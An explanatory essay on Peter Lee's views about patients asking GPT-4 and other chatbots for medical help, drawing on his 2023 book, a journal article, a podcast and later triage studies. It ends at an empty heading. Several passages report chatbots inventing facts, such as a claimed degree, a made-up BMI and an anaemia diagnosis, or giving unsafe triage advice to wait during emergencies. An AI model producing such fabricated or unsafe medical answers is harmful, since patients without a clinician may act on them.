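# Peter Lee on patients using GPT-4 and other chatbots for health advice

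## Peter Lee, GPT-4 and the 2023 book's view of patients

Peter Lee is a computer scientist and a senior executive at Microsoft. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about patients who ask chatbots medical questions. They ask about symptoms, test results, bills and their own medical records, and some want a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment. Often no clinician sees these conversations.

Lee set out his views in a 2023 book with two coauthors, a journal article from the same spring, and a 2025 podcast series in which he mostly asks the questions. He did not write the book's chapter on patients, so it takes some care to work out what he himself thinks.

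### Lee's career and Microsoft's stake

Lee formerly headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University and was a director at DARPA, the US military's research agency. When the book came out, he was Microsoft's corporate vice president for research and incubations and had spent six years working on uses of AI in healthcare and the life sciences. In March 2025 he introduced himself as president of Microsoft Research, and Microsoft now lists him as president of Microsoft Science. He is not a physician. In *First Contact*, the book's opening chapter, Lee describes himself as "no hype-monger" and then says systems like GPT-4 may be the most important technological advance of his lifetime.

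Lee's employer, Microsoft, has a financial stake in the technology he is assessing. It is a partner of OpenAI, which built GPT-4, and both companies assigned Lee to study the model's medical uses. In the introduction to his podcast series, Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* (2025), he recalled that Microsoft had been on the verge of "making a big bet" on the technology. Microsoft also bought Nuance Communications, which makes software for writing up medical visits, in 2021, and in his second chapter Lee openly calls clinical paperwork a business opportunity for the company.

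Nuance sells to hospitals and doctors, but Microsoft's search business gives it a commercial reason to care where patients take their health questions next. In *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*, the Microsoft Research podcast's episode on patients, Lee said that healthcare is among the top three categories of consumer queries in Microsoft's search and advertising businesses.

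Lee and his coauthors say that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard Medical School had no editorial control over the book, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the foreword. Lee says he was sceptical at first. When Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI introduced him to the system, he thought their claims could not be true, and it annoyed him to see colleagues taken in.

Lee could still be right, but these circumstances affect how much weight his 2023 evidence can carry, because he chose which conversations to print and hardly anyone outside a small invited group could have repeated them before GPT-4's release. He sensibly printed mostly GPT-4's first reply to each prompt rather than the best of several, but he still chose which questions to include.

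### GPT-4 and how Lee came to test it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a vast amount of text to produce fitting replies to whatever people typed. OpenAI released it in March 2023, less than six months after launching ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model. GPT-4 answered questions in prose, rather than with a search engine's page of links, and kept track of the conversation. In his first example, Lee asks about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and then whether anyone with type 2 diabetes can take "it". The second answer is still about metformin.

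OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specially for medicine. Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023), in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, explain that the training data came from open sources on the internet, including medical texts and research papers, and contained no private health records. Even so, GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when Lee's team gave it the US Medical Licensing Examination. But a worried person at home has to work out which facts are relevant and put them in order, which an exam question has already done for the person answering it.

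Altman writes in the foreword that he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, decided to let a small number of people try the system early, to learn what it might mean in a few fields, including medicine. Lee used it every day for more than six months before the public release, which puts his start in the late summer of 2022, and he says he had thousands of chat sessions with it. The system, then codenamed Davinci3, was more erratic than the version later released to the public. In one early experiment, prompted by Lee's worry about his ailing father, its reply reproached him for what he had asked it to do.

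Lee knew he needed a doctor's help, so he turned to Isaac Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School. The third author was Carey Goldberg, a medical and science journalist who had worked for *The New York Times* and the *Boston Globe*, among others.

Lee, Goldberg and Kohane wrote *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023) in secret because OpenAI had not yet disclosed that GPT-4 existed. "We had to make some guesses," Lee said in 2025, including about how AI might change things for a patient trying to navigate the healthcare system. According to *new book on chatgpt in medicine* (2023), a blog post by a friend of two of them, Lee's epilogue gives 16 March 2023 as the day they finished. OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month, and Pearson published the e-book on 14 April. ChatGPT had been public since the previous November, but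 they could only extrapolate what ordinary patients would do with GPT-4 from their own sessions and from years of people looking up symptoms online.

### Hallucination and the human in the loop

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. In Lee's example, he followed his metformin questions by asking Davinci3 how it had learned so much about the drug, and the reply mentioned a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. The released version of GPT-4 answered the same question truthfully, but Lee kept his warning that fabrication remained "a real possibility" and that medical use would need care.

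The usual remedy is a human in the loop, a person who checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. In the 2025 episode on patients, Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate who survived advanced kidney cancer, described a similar arrangement to Lee. During his treatment in 2007, he learned a great deal from an online group of fellow patients, and he checked with his clinicians before acting on any of it.

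Lee wrote the first three chapters of *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, and in them the person checking GPT-4's output is nearly always a professional. Pearson also circulated these chapters, with the front matter and a prologue, in a pre-publication review copy whose wording may differ in places from the finished book. The prologue is fiction about a hospital resident who consults GPT-4 on her phone and looks up the research before she treats anyone. In Chapter 2, Lee insists on human review of anything GPT-4 produces, and he closes by asking how to keep the system subordinate to the judgement, experience and empathy of human doctors.

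Yet Lee also expected most users to be people like himself, with no medical training. Chapter 1 says so outright.

One of his demonstrations for such readers shows, apparently unintentionally, how hard the checking can be. In Chapter 2 he gives GPT-4 an explanation of benefits, the notice in which an American health insurer lists what it has paid and what the patient owes. GPT-4 replies that the allowed amount is $116.62, the insurer's payment is $102.23, and the remainder is $24.39. The first two figures differ by $14.39, so at least one of the three is wrong. The review copy presents the exchange as a success and doesn't mention the $10 discrepancy. Lee's general advice is to verify, but few people check the subtraction in a fluent explanation that seems to have cleared things up.

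### The book's position on patients

Chapter 5 of the book, "The AI-Augmented Patient", discusses patients who use GPT-4 without supervision. Lee read a passage from it aloud to listeners in 2025 and then told them that Goldberg had written the chapter. In the passage, she grants that keeping a human in the loop seems to be the solution to GPT-4's inaccuracy in healthcare settings, at least for now, but adds that "it matters which humans are in the loop". She points to "Dr. Google", a nickname for diagnosing oneself with a search engine, and to the flood of false claims about COVID, and writes that leaving patients to their own devices "can be rife with pitfalls". She is also sure that the public will want to use GPT-4 a lot for medical information.

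The passage predicts that people will use GPT-4 for health advice and warns about it, but offers no way to stop them. It also leaves open who the right human would be when a patient is alone with a phone. The comparison with Dr. Google is useful but limited. Someone reading search results can at least see that the pages disagree, while a chatbot gives one smooth answer, which saves the reader a lot of sorting through pages but hides the disagreement.

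The rest of the chapter is more hopeful, to judge by its headings in the contents list for O'Reilly's *The AI Revolution in Medicine*: "The Have-Nots", "The new triad", "Informed choices", "Better wellness" and "Therapeutic AI?", the last with a question mark. Lee later boiled the book's vision for patients down to three roles:

- a lifeline, especially for people without easy access to adequate care
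- a research partner that helps people make sense of the providers and treatments available to them
- a third member of a care team that has traditionally consisted of doctor and patient

The book's strongest moral argument is that GPT-4 could help people who lack decent healthcare. In his foreword, Altman says there are billions of them. *new book on chatgpt in medicine* reports that Chapter 5 quotes Jim Weinstein, a specialist in health equity, who thought GPT-4 could be a valuable partner for the 100 million Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. He also expected it to cut unnecessary costs by helping patients understand their options. Goldberg, who wrote the chapter, did not work at Microsoft, but Weinstein did.

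The book's safety advice fits worst when the chatbot is a lifeline. When the chatbot joins a care team, a doctor is there to catch its mistakes, and a patient who uses it for research can bring the results to an appointment. Someone with no access to care has the most to gain from a good answer but has nobody to ask whether an answer is bad. A defender of the book could reasonably reply that the fair comparison for this person is Dr. Google or no advice at all. Whether that holds depends on how often the answers are wrong and what people do with them, and nobody had those numbers in March 2023.

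The care-team idea appeared under Lee's name in 2023, in Chapter 2, which describes a "triad" of doctor, patient and AI assistant and suggests adding a second AI to check the work of all three. The warning about Dr. Google is Goldberg's. In the 2025 episode, Lee credited her with the chapter, then a few sentences later introduced the three roles with "in our book, we suggested". He had also used "we" a month earlier in Microsoft Research's *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, where "we predicted" refers to the book's forecasts for doctors. It is therefore fair to attribute the three roles to Lee from April 2025 on, though he hedged them with "potentially" and "maybe". The 2023 wording of the patient chapter is Goldberg's, and Microsoft Research lists two articles she wrote on patients' use of AI in 2024.

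### The New England Journal of Medicine article

Lee's other publication that spring, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 March 2023, contains much less about patients. Lee wrote it with Sébastien Bubeck, then also at Microsoft Research, and Joseph Petro of Nuance. They admit their bias as employees of "the entities that created GPT-4". The journal lists Kohane as a guest editor of its "AI in Medicine" section.

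They name five areas of study: documentation, data exchange between systems, diagnosis, research and education. They then give three examples, all run in December 2022 on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. In the first, GPT-4 writes a medical note from the transcript of a visit and includes an invented figure. The second is a question from the medical licensing exam. The third is a "curbside consult", a quick question that a doctor asks a colleague, about a patient with chronic lung disease who is short of breath.

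Lee and colleagues discuss patients only briefly. They open with the metformin conversation, in which the user sounds like a layperson and GPT-4 refers them back to their doctor. In one sentence, they note that the system can decipher insurance notices and laboratory tests for readers who do not know the terms. Near the end, they predict that medical professionals "as well as" patients will use chatbots more and more. They ask how far a user can trust GPT-4 and how much checking its output needs, and leave both questions open. They close by hoping that these tools will help health care providers give the best care possible.

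The article contains little evidence about patients. It consists of sample transcripts and an exam score, with no test of what laypeople ask, what they understand of the reply or what they do next.

### The Revisited series

Two years later, Lee returned to the book in a podcast. After a short introduction on 6 March 2025, Microsoft Research released eleven episodes between 20 March and 21 August, all hosted by Lee. He reads a passage from the book, asks what he and his coauthors got right and wrong, and then interviews guests, including hospital executives, a medical student and Bill Gates. Goldberg and Kohane return for roundtables in May and August. The third episode, released on 17 April, is about patients, and its guests are deBronkart and Christina Farr, a healthcare investor and former journalist. Neither guest was there as an opponent. DeBronkart, writing as e-Patient Dave (2023),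 had already reviewed *The AI Revolution in Medicine* and called it the "best book by far on AI in healthcare". The guests do much of the talking, so the evidence for Lee's own opinions has to come from his introductions, asides and stories. When he says "right" or "yeah" during someone else's answer, he may only be being polite.

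## How Lee thinks a chatbot helps patients

Lee uses "patient empowerment" to mean that patients and families understand their own care and take a fuller part in decisions about it. In the April 2025 episode from Microsoft Research, he gives fairly modest examples, such as a chatbot explaining a confusing bill or report, or suggesting what to ask the doctor. He also treats empowerment as a feeling. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, an interview from 2023, he recalled that GPT-4 had helped his family "feel more in control" during his father's illness. That feeling has some value for a worried family, but people who feel in control can still misunderstand a blood test.

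Lee's examples mix four things that a patient might do with a chatbot:

- Explaining a document: the patient uploads a test result, bill or chart and asks what it means.
- Preparing questions: the patient asks what to raise with a clinician.
- Getting a second opinion: a clinician has proposed a diagnosis or treatment, and the patient asks the chatbot for its own.
- Replacing a visit: the patient acts on the chatbot's answer and sees nobody.

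In April 2025 Lee mentioned a second opinion on a severe diagnosis and help with a medical bill in the same sentence, as dramatic and everyday examples of the same kind of help. The second opinion is much riskier, because a patient who turns down chemotherapy on a chatbot's advice may not get another chance at treatment, whereas someone who misreads a bill can call the insurer.

### Blood counts, insurance notices and a 15-minute call

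Nearly all of Lee's own examples involve using a chatbot to explain documents and prepare questions. Four days after his annual physical in 2023, he received a PDF of his complete blood count, a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets. To him it was "just a pile of numbers". He told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that it was empowering to give GPT-4 this kind of file and ask what it meant, whether anything needed his attention, and what he should ask his doctor.

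A patient who asks whether anything needs attention is asking for a judgement about the result as well as an explanation. If the answer is no, the patient may never ring the doctor. Lee doesn't report his numbers or how GPT-4 interpreted them.

He also uses GPT-4 to read the explanation of benefits that his employer's health plan sends whenever someone in his family has a procedure. That December he joked to a conference of healthcare professionals that senior insurance executives can't read these notices either, according to Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023). Few people would object to this use, since a mistake would cost money rather than harm anyone's health. But reading these notices takes some arithmetic, as with the unexplained $10 in the notice in his book, and Lee warned the same audience that models like GPT-4 do not calculate perfectly.

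Lee has more than once told the story of his father, who died in 2023 after almost two years of illness. His father lived in Los Angeles and saw a primary care doctor and two specialists. Lee was in the Pacific Northwest and his two sisters were in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, so they had to manage their father's care from a distance, and they began to fall out. They would book a 15-minute phone call with one of the specialists and then squabble over how to use it.

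So they gave GPT-4 the test results, notes, medication list and their own latest observations, told it the call was coming up, and asked how best to use the time. In the version Lee told in April 2025, they wanted the two or three most important questions. He says this "brought the temperature down" and removed a source of conflict between siblings who all wanted to look after their father.

Lee credits GPT-4 with easing a family quarrel and helping the family plan a short call with a specialist. He doesn't claim that it found anything the doctors had missed, or say which questions it proposed and what the specialist thought of them. The specialist could correct a bad question during the call, and nothing in Lee's account suggests that the family changed a drug or a dose on GPT-4's advice. Preparing for a call with a specialist is probably the safest way to use a chatbot in a serious illness,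 which makes this the most persuasive of Lee's cases. A written checklist might also have calmed the siblings, but they couldn't have used one to process all those reports.

Patients with good questions still need a doctor who has time to answer them. In the August 2025 finale from Microsoft Research, Lee played a clip of Daniel Chen, a medical student. When patients bring in lists, Chen sits down with them and explains, for instance, why he doubts they have meningitis. Kohane thought this missed the bigger point, since Chen will still have to see a set number of patients an hour in 2030. Kohane suggested that AI could explain the doctor's reasoning to patients and propose the one or two questions most worth asking, which is close to what Lee's family had done.

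### Second opinions and skipped visits

Lee gives less evidence that chatbots help as a second opinion. He told deBronkart that people had uploaded their lab results to AI and got a different diagnosis or treatment suggestion, which in several published cases saved their lives, but he did not name any of the cases.

Kohane gave a much fuller example in August. While he and Lee were still writing the book, his former student Atul Butte, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that he had a rare tumour. Butte's wife sent Kohane the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations, and Kohane asked GPT-4 about treatment. The reply cast doubt on the diagnosis because the mutations were not typical of that tumour, and the doctors had in fact got it wrong. The result was impressive, but Butte's wife has a doctorate in biology and Kohane is a doctor, so we can learn little from the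 case about what a layperson would have typed or how they would have read the reply.

Lee's own story about a patient who disagreed with her doctors is an odd example of patient empowerment, because GPT-4 was used to help the doctors. Lee's colleague Greg Moore, a neuroradiologist, had a friend with cancer who wanted an experimental immunotherapy instead of the chemotherapy her specialists advised. The specialists asked Moore to explain their decision to her, and he consulted GPT-4, which was not yet public, about how to do it. The advice may well have been good. Lee remembers that he and Moore were astonished when the response ended with a question about whether Moore was getting enough support himself.

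In August 2025 Goldberg asked Lee whether he would be happy with a doctor who did not use generative AI. Lee answered that in a complex or mysterious case he would want the doctor to use it for a second opinion. He would also use it himself, if only to understand his chart, and he couldn't see why anyone wouldn't. Understanding his chart was the only purpose he named for his own use, so he was not telling patients to get second opinions from a chatbot. Kohane agreed with Lee, calling AI "such a cheap second opinion" and adding that any disagreement between it and the doctor is worth discussing, which assumes the patient has a doctor to discuss it with.

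In 2023, Lee advised clinicians to do their own work first and then use AI as a "second set of eyes". He had told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that GPT-4 could be good at critique even where people were better at producing the content. Laypeople have no diagnosis of their own for a chatbot to critique, but they can give it their doctor's, which is a decent reason to see the doctor first.

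None of Lee's cases shows a chatbot replacing a visit. DeBronkart raised the idea, pointing out that people often try to solve a problem with a chatbot because they can't get an appointment. He expects to solve more of his own problems this way, though he can't imagine a world without human clinicians. Lee agreed that people would always want the human connection.

Lee went further in the May 2025 Microsoft Research roundtable. He expected machines to take over more and more of doctors' skills, until patients would object to a doctor working without them. He thought people would still need human doctors because they want the comfort of a trusted authority figure. But if doctors are there mainly to comfort patients, it isn't clear who will catch the machine's mistakes.

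### An illustration: one blood count, four uses

In this invented example, a 58-year-old man's blood count shows a haemoglobin of 10.9 grams per decilitre, below the laboratory's normal range, which starts at 13.5. His red cells are also unusually small.

He asks a chatbot to explain the result. He learns that haemoglobin carries oxygen, that his level counts as anaemia, and that small red cells often point to a lack of iron. All of this is correct, but in a man of his age a lack of iron can mean slow bleeding from the gut. If the explanation leaves that out, he may think he only needs to eat more iron-rich food.

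Then he asks what to raise with his doctor. The chatbot gives him a sensible list: a test of his iron stores, whether he could be bleeding, and whether he needs a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The list leaves out ibuprofen, which can make the stomach bleed, because he hasn't mentioned that he takes it most days for a bad knee. A careful doctor will ask about painkillers anyway.

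Suppose the doctor prescribes iron tablets and a repeat test in three months. The patient asks the chatbot for a second opinion, and it recommends looking for a source of bleeding now. This advice could be very useful, or it could be a false alarm if the doctor knows that the patient had a normal colonoscopy a few months ago and the patient forgot to mention it to the chatbot. The patient needs to discuss the disagreement with the doctor to find out which.

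If he uses the chatbot instead of a visit, he buys iron tablets, feels better after a month and forgets about it. Nothing he read was false, but nobody examined him, ordered another test or noticed that he never came back. If a tumour is causing the bleeding, it has had months to grow.

### What Lee took from Dave deBronkart

Lee's best example of a patient doing his own research well is deBronkart, who did it without AI. In late 2006 he took a printed letter with 13 items to his annual check-up. One was a stiff shoulder, and the X-ray happened to show a growth in his lung, where the kidney cancer had already spread. In the best available study, patients like him had a median survival of 24 weeks.

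The online group deBronkart learned from was a plain-text mailing list that his doctor, Danny Sands, had suggested. Its members knew from experience how to get through the often lethal side effects of the drug he was about to take. His oncologist later said in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that deBronkart might not have tolerated enough of the drug without this preparation. When Lee pressed him on conflicts between the group and the hospital, deBronkart replied that opinions sometimes differed, but he could not think of a time when he was committed to advice that his doctors opposed.

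Lee told deBronkart that he also does his own research and brings checklists to appointments, and that he has sometimes sensed this makes his doctor a little uncomfortable.

DeBronkart bases his advice to patients on what he calls "Hugo's Law", after the patient advocate Hugo Campos, who told him, "I don't ask it for answers. I use it to help me think." This means asking follow-up questions, trying out alternatives and coming back months later with a new thought. DeBronkart sometimes spends hours on this at home, without taking up his doctors' time, and then asks the chatbot to condense the whole conversation into a single prompt. Hugo's Law suits explaining a document or preparing questions, but is less helpful to someone who has to decide that night whether to go to hospital.

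Lee answered "Yes, absolutely", but his closing remarks, recorded without his guest, are better evidence of his own view. In them, he concluded that doing your own research can save your life, and that ideally you do it in a way that lets you work with your caregivers. He also took away that informal patient groups sometimes have more up-to-date knowledge than doctors, and thought AI would probably make such groups more effective.

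The story is somewhat weak support for chatbots, though, because deBronkart's group gave him knowledge that was missing from the medical literature, and a model that had learned from published text might have lacked it too. When Lee asked what difference GPT-4 would have made in 2007, deBronkart answered that the group would first have had to figure out what it did. In May, Goldberg raised another reservation, that deBronkart is an "off-the-charts, brilliant patient" and not a typical one.

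### Medical records and privacy

Near the end of the interview, deBronkart argued that AI and patients both need all the data to do their best. He told Lee about James Cummings, who has two children with rare genetic mutations and deals with four hospitals. All four use Epic's record software, yet the doctors can't see one another's data, so Cummings compiles it and brings it to them. Another parent, Courtney Hofmann, typed everything into GPT after her son had seen 17 doctors in three years, and she has since founded a company to automate the gathering of records. DeBronkart wants a rule against keeping data from people who need it, partly so that entrepreneurs can build better tools for patients.

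The Cures Act already requires US health systems to give patients their full records, according to Northwestern Now's *When it comes to health care, how can AI help — or hurt* (2026). In 2023, GeekWire reported Lee's view that GPT-4 could help convert records between the incompatible formats that get in patients' way.

But patients who upload their records to a consumer chatbot usually take them outside the protection of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA covers healthcare providers and insurers, and the United States has no general privacy law to fill the gap, as the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Some state laws may still apply, but in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT*, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that patients' protection depends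 largely on the company's own terms, which it can change.

Cohen also doubts that more data always means better advice. When a doctor refers a woman with a new breast mass to a surgeon, he says, the doctor sends the scans, the pathology and the relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. This selection protects her privacy and shows the surgeon where to look. A chatbot given the whole file lacks that guidance, and it may treat a prejudiced old note as accurate, such as one that calls a patient with sickle cell disease drug-seeking. For these reasons, Cohen does not equate a chatbot's answer with a clinician's second opinion. He knows of no study that has tested what happens when patients upload their entire record.

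Cohen and deBronkart are thinking of different patients. Cohen's surgeon already knows what the problem is, while Hofmann couldn't tell which part of her son's history mattered. Someone with a question like Lee's about a blood count could remove their name, send one page and still get a useful explanation. A second opinion, the riskier use, would need more of the file, so the patient would have to give up more privacy.

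Technology companies now invite people to share all their health data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, which combines medical records, lab results and data from wearable devices, as Nolan reported in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (2026). In *Introducing Copilot Health* (2026), Gross, Hames and colleagues appeal to anyone who has looked at a test result they didn't understand or forgotten their questions once the consultation began. Lee's own stories best support using a chatbot for these two problems.

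OpenAI says it will keep health information separate from other chats and will not train its models on it. Microsoft says it will encrypt the data and will not use it to improve its AI or target advertisements, according to The Star's *AI chatbots want your health records. Tread carefully* (2026). These commitments are sensible, but they are company policy, whereas a hospital has a legal duty under HIPAA to protect patient data.

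Lee says little about privacy in his interviews about patients, even when he describes uploading his father's records. In April 2025 Farr brought up HIPAA as a reason some health services need an app, and he replied that AI might make apps unnecessary. A month later Goldberg wished for a service that could take her whole medical record without privacy worries. Lee called this "a good prompt" and moved on to the next episode. *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (2026), an interview on Lifers with Christina Farr, was released two days before Copilot Health, and its published topic list includes no segment on patients' records or privacy. The assurance about private health records in his 2023 journal article concerned GPT-4's training data, not the records that patients upload.

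## Errors and misplaced trust when no clinician checks

Lee thinks people get into trouble with GPT-4 partly because they expect it to work like an ordinary computer, which returns exactly what someone stored in it and calculates without mistakes. GPT-4 does neither reliably, and in 2023 Lee told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that such systems are "reasoning engines". He borrowed a suggestion from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School to treat ChatGPT like an intern. But patients at home usually can't supervise a chatbot the way a doctor supervises an intern, because they have less medical knowledge than it has.

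### One error and its correction

In the 2023 journal article, for example, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the transcript of a visit by a 20-year-old runner with anorexia and asked for the doctor's note. The note put her body-mass index at 14.8. The transcript gives her height, 5 feet 5 inches, but not her weight, so GPT-4 had no basis for the figure. In a new session, they gave GPT-4 the transcript and the note and asked which facts in the note were not in the transcript. GPT-4 identified the body-mass index. The clinician then supplied the weight, 87 pounds, and GPT-4 revised the note.

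Lee and colleagues present such rereading as one way to handle hallucinations, and it caught the invented figure. They also report that the released version of GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. But the revised note still gives a BMI of 14.8, when 87 pounds at that height gives 14.5. In it, the doctor also orders a blood count to assess "her anemia", though nobody had said she was anaemic. Both versions describe a talk with the patient and her mother about possible hospital treatment, but the transcript ends before the mother comes in.

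The arithmetic slip is harmless, but an anaemia diagnosis that nobody made could carry over from one of the patient's records to the next. The clinician who examined her could delete it, but a patient reading the same note at home might well believe it.

### Hallucination since 2023

In the Microsoft Research roundtable in May 2025, Goldberg told Lee that she kept hearing conflicting accounts of whether hallucinations were getting better. Lee answered that rates had fallen dramatically in base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could solve much harder problems but "at least at the moment" were hallucinating more. He had once expected retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, to solve hallucination, but the problem had turned out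 to be a lot harder.

Lee gave no figures. Crooks and Liars (2026), a political blog, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that internal data showed many new models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including hallucinations. The claim may well be true, but it is the company's account of its own data. Independent researchers who studied health chatbots in 2026 mostly measured other things, such as whether the chatbot named the right condition or sent people to the right place for care. A chatbot can get every fact right and still tell someone who should be in hospital to stay at home.

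### Who checks the answer

Lee's warnings and Goldberg's chapter on patients together make a short argument:

1. Chatbots make medical errors, and some of these are fluent and hard to spot.
2. The errors are tolerable if a competent person checks the answer before anyone acts on it.
3. A patient alone often cannot do this check.

It follows that some patients will act on errors that a clinician would have caught.

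Lee advises doctors and nurses to do their own work first and then use AI as a "second set of eyes". This advice shows how much the second premise requires. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the chatbot's, but a patient with chest pain would first have to diagnose himself. Kohane made a similar assumption in the May roundtable. He worried less about hallucinations than before, partly because doctors ask well-framed questions and judge the answers independently.

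Lee also played a clip that counts somewhat against the third premise. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician at Stanford, had spotted a wrong dose of Tylenol in an after-visit summary. When she gave ChatGPT the summary and asked whether it had any mistakes, ChatGPT also found the error. A patient could have asked the same question, but Daneshjou already knew the answer. A patient would have had to decide whether to believe ChatGPT or the clinic.

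Even trained people may be worse at checking than the argument requires. In the August 2025 finale from Microsoft Research, Bubeck described a study in which doctors alone were right about 75 percent of the time and ChatGPT alone 90 percent. Doctors using ChatGPT scored 80 percent, worse than ChatGPT alone, which Kohane blamed on the effort it takes to give a chatbot the right context. Lee called the result odd, noted that it was just one test, and said he had not decided what to make of it.

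Kohane can accept all three premises and still think patients should use chatbots, because he compares chatbots with the medicine people can get today rather than the medicine we would like to have. In Boston, he said, even resident doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care physician. People facing a six-month wait send a chatbot a photo of their rash because they have nobody else to ask. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, takes much the same view in Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), where he thinks a chatbot's advice is substantially better than nothing and better than a second cousin's.

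Kohane added one condition, that AI must not cause catastrophic harm that nobody notices. He imagined a system that set a drug's dose 20 percent too high, so that complications rose from 1 percent of patients to 5 percent. To catch such errors, he wants a log of the AI version, data and context behind every decision. Goldberg complained that nobody was even systematically gathering patients' good and bad experiences.

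Kohane's reply is persuasive when a patient has a rash and faces a six-month wait. But he only says what to compare, and someone still has to make the comparison.

### What laypeople did with a chatbot

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to read everyday medical scenarios as if they were the patient (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

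The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups did about equally well at deciding where to seek help, and only 43 percent of all their answers were right. The models alone were right about this only 56.3 percent of the time.

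Some of the loss happened because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the exchange, in which the user who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. A doctor would have asked the other user how quickly the headache started and how bad it was.

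Users lost more correct answers when they chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Of all the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0 percent were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those users listed at the end. This is good evidence for the third premise, because people who could reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones would have improved much more on the chatbot's list. A few users did steer the conversation away from mistakes.

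The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms better, though they may also be frightened. Nobody in the control group had to wait six months after choosing to see a doctor, so the trial only partly addresses Kohane's point.

Riddle reported OpenAI's reply that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. GPT-4o is out of date, but a newer model has little room to improve on naming a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, and most of the problems arose when people used the chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. One of the team goes further in a Gavi article, *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that triage studies of newer versions suggest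 the same problems remain.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best-known of these triage studies had no lay participants. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether they had insurance. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was.

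ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it under-triaged 52 percent of the cases that counted as emergencies in the study's analysis. In one asthma scenario, it identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Fewer hallucinations would not have prevented that error, because it had the facts right. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites the study's finding that it also recommended too much care in 64.8 percent of the cases that people could have managed at home. Its alerts for a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

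Kohane, who was not involved, commented that chatbots in 2026 are "least safe at the clinical extremes". This fits his earlier defence of them. Someone with a rash may face a six-month wait, but someone who can't breathe can usually go to an emergency department that night, so a chatbot that talks them out of going leaves them worse off.

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found some merit in this objection. The 52 percent comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Across their 16 versions, ChatGPT Health got 33 of 64 answers wrong, and 28 of the errors were about asthma. The prompts also required an answer of one of four letters and forbade clarifying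 questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested the standard version of each scenario on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on ChatGPT Health. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompts and 50 percent of the time when the cases were written as ordinary patient messages and the models could answer in prose. None of these prose answers recommended staying at home, however. They typically recommended being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if a blood test result was high or the patient could not do the test. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers judged both safe.

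So 52 percent is not the chance that a chatbot will miss an emergency. But 60 percent of the prose answers, across all 60 scenarios, made going to hospital or getting more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Advice that depends on a ketone reading, for example, is sensible for someone who has a meter and understands the result. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, told Riddle that people should not use AI to triage emergencies at all. He recommends using it just before or after seeing a doctor, as Lee's family did with GPT-4.

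### Chatbots that ask the questions

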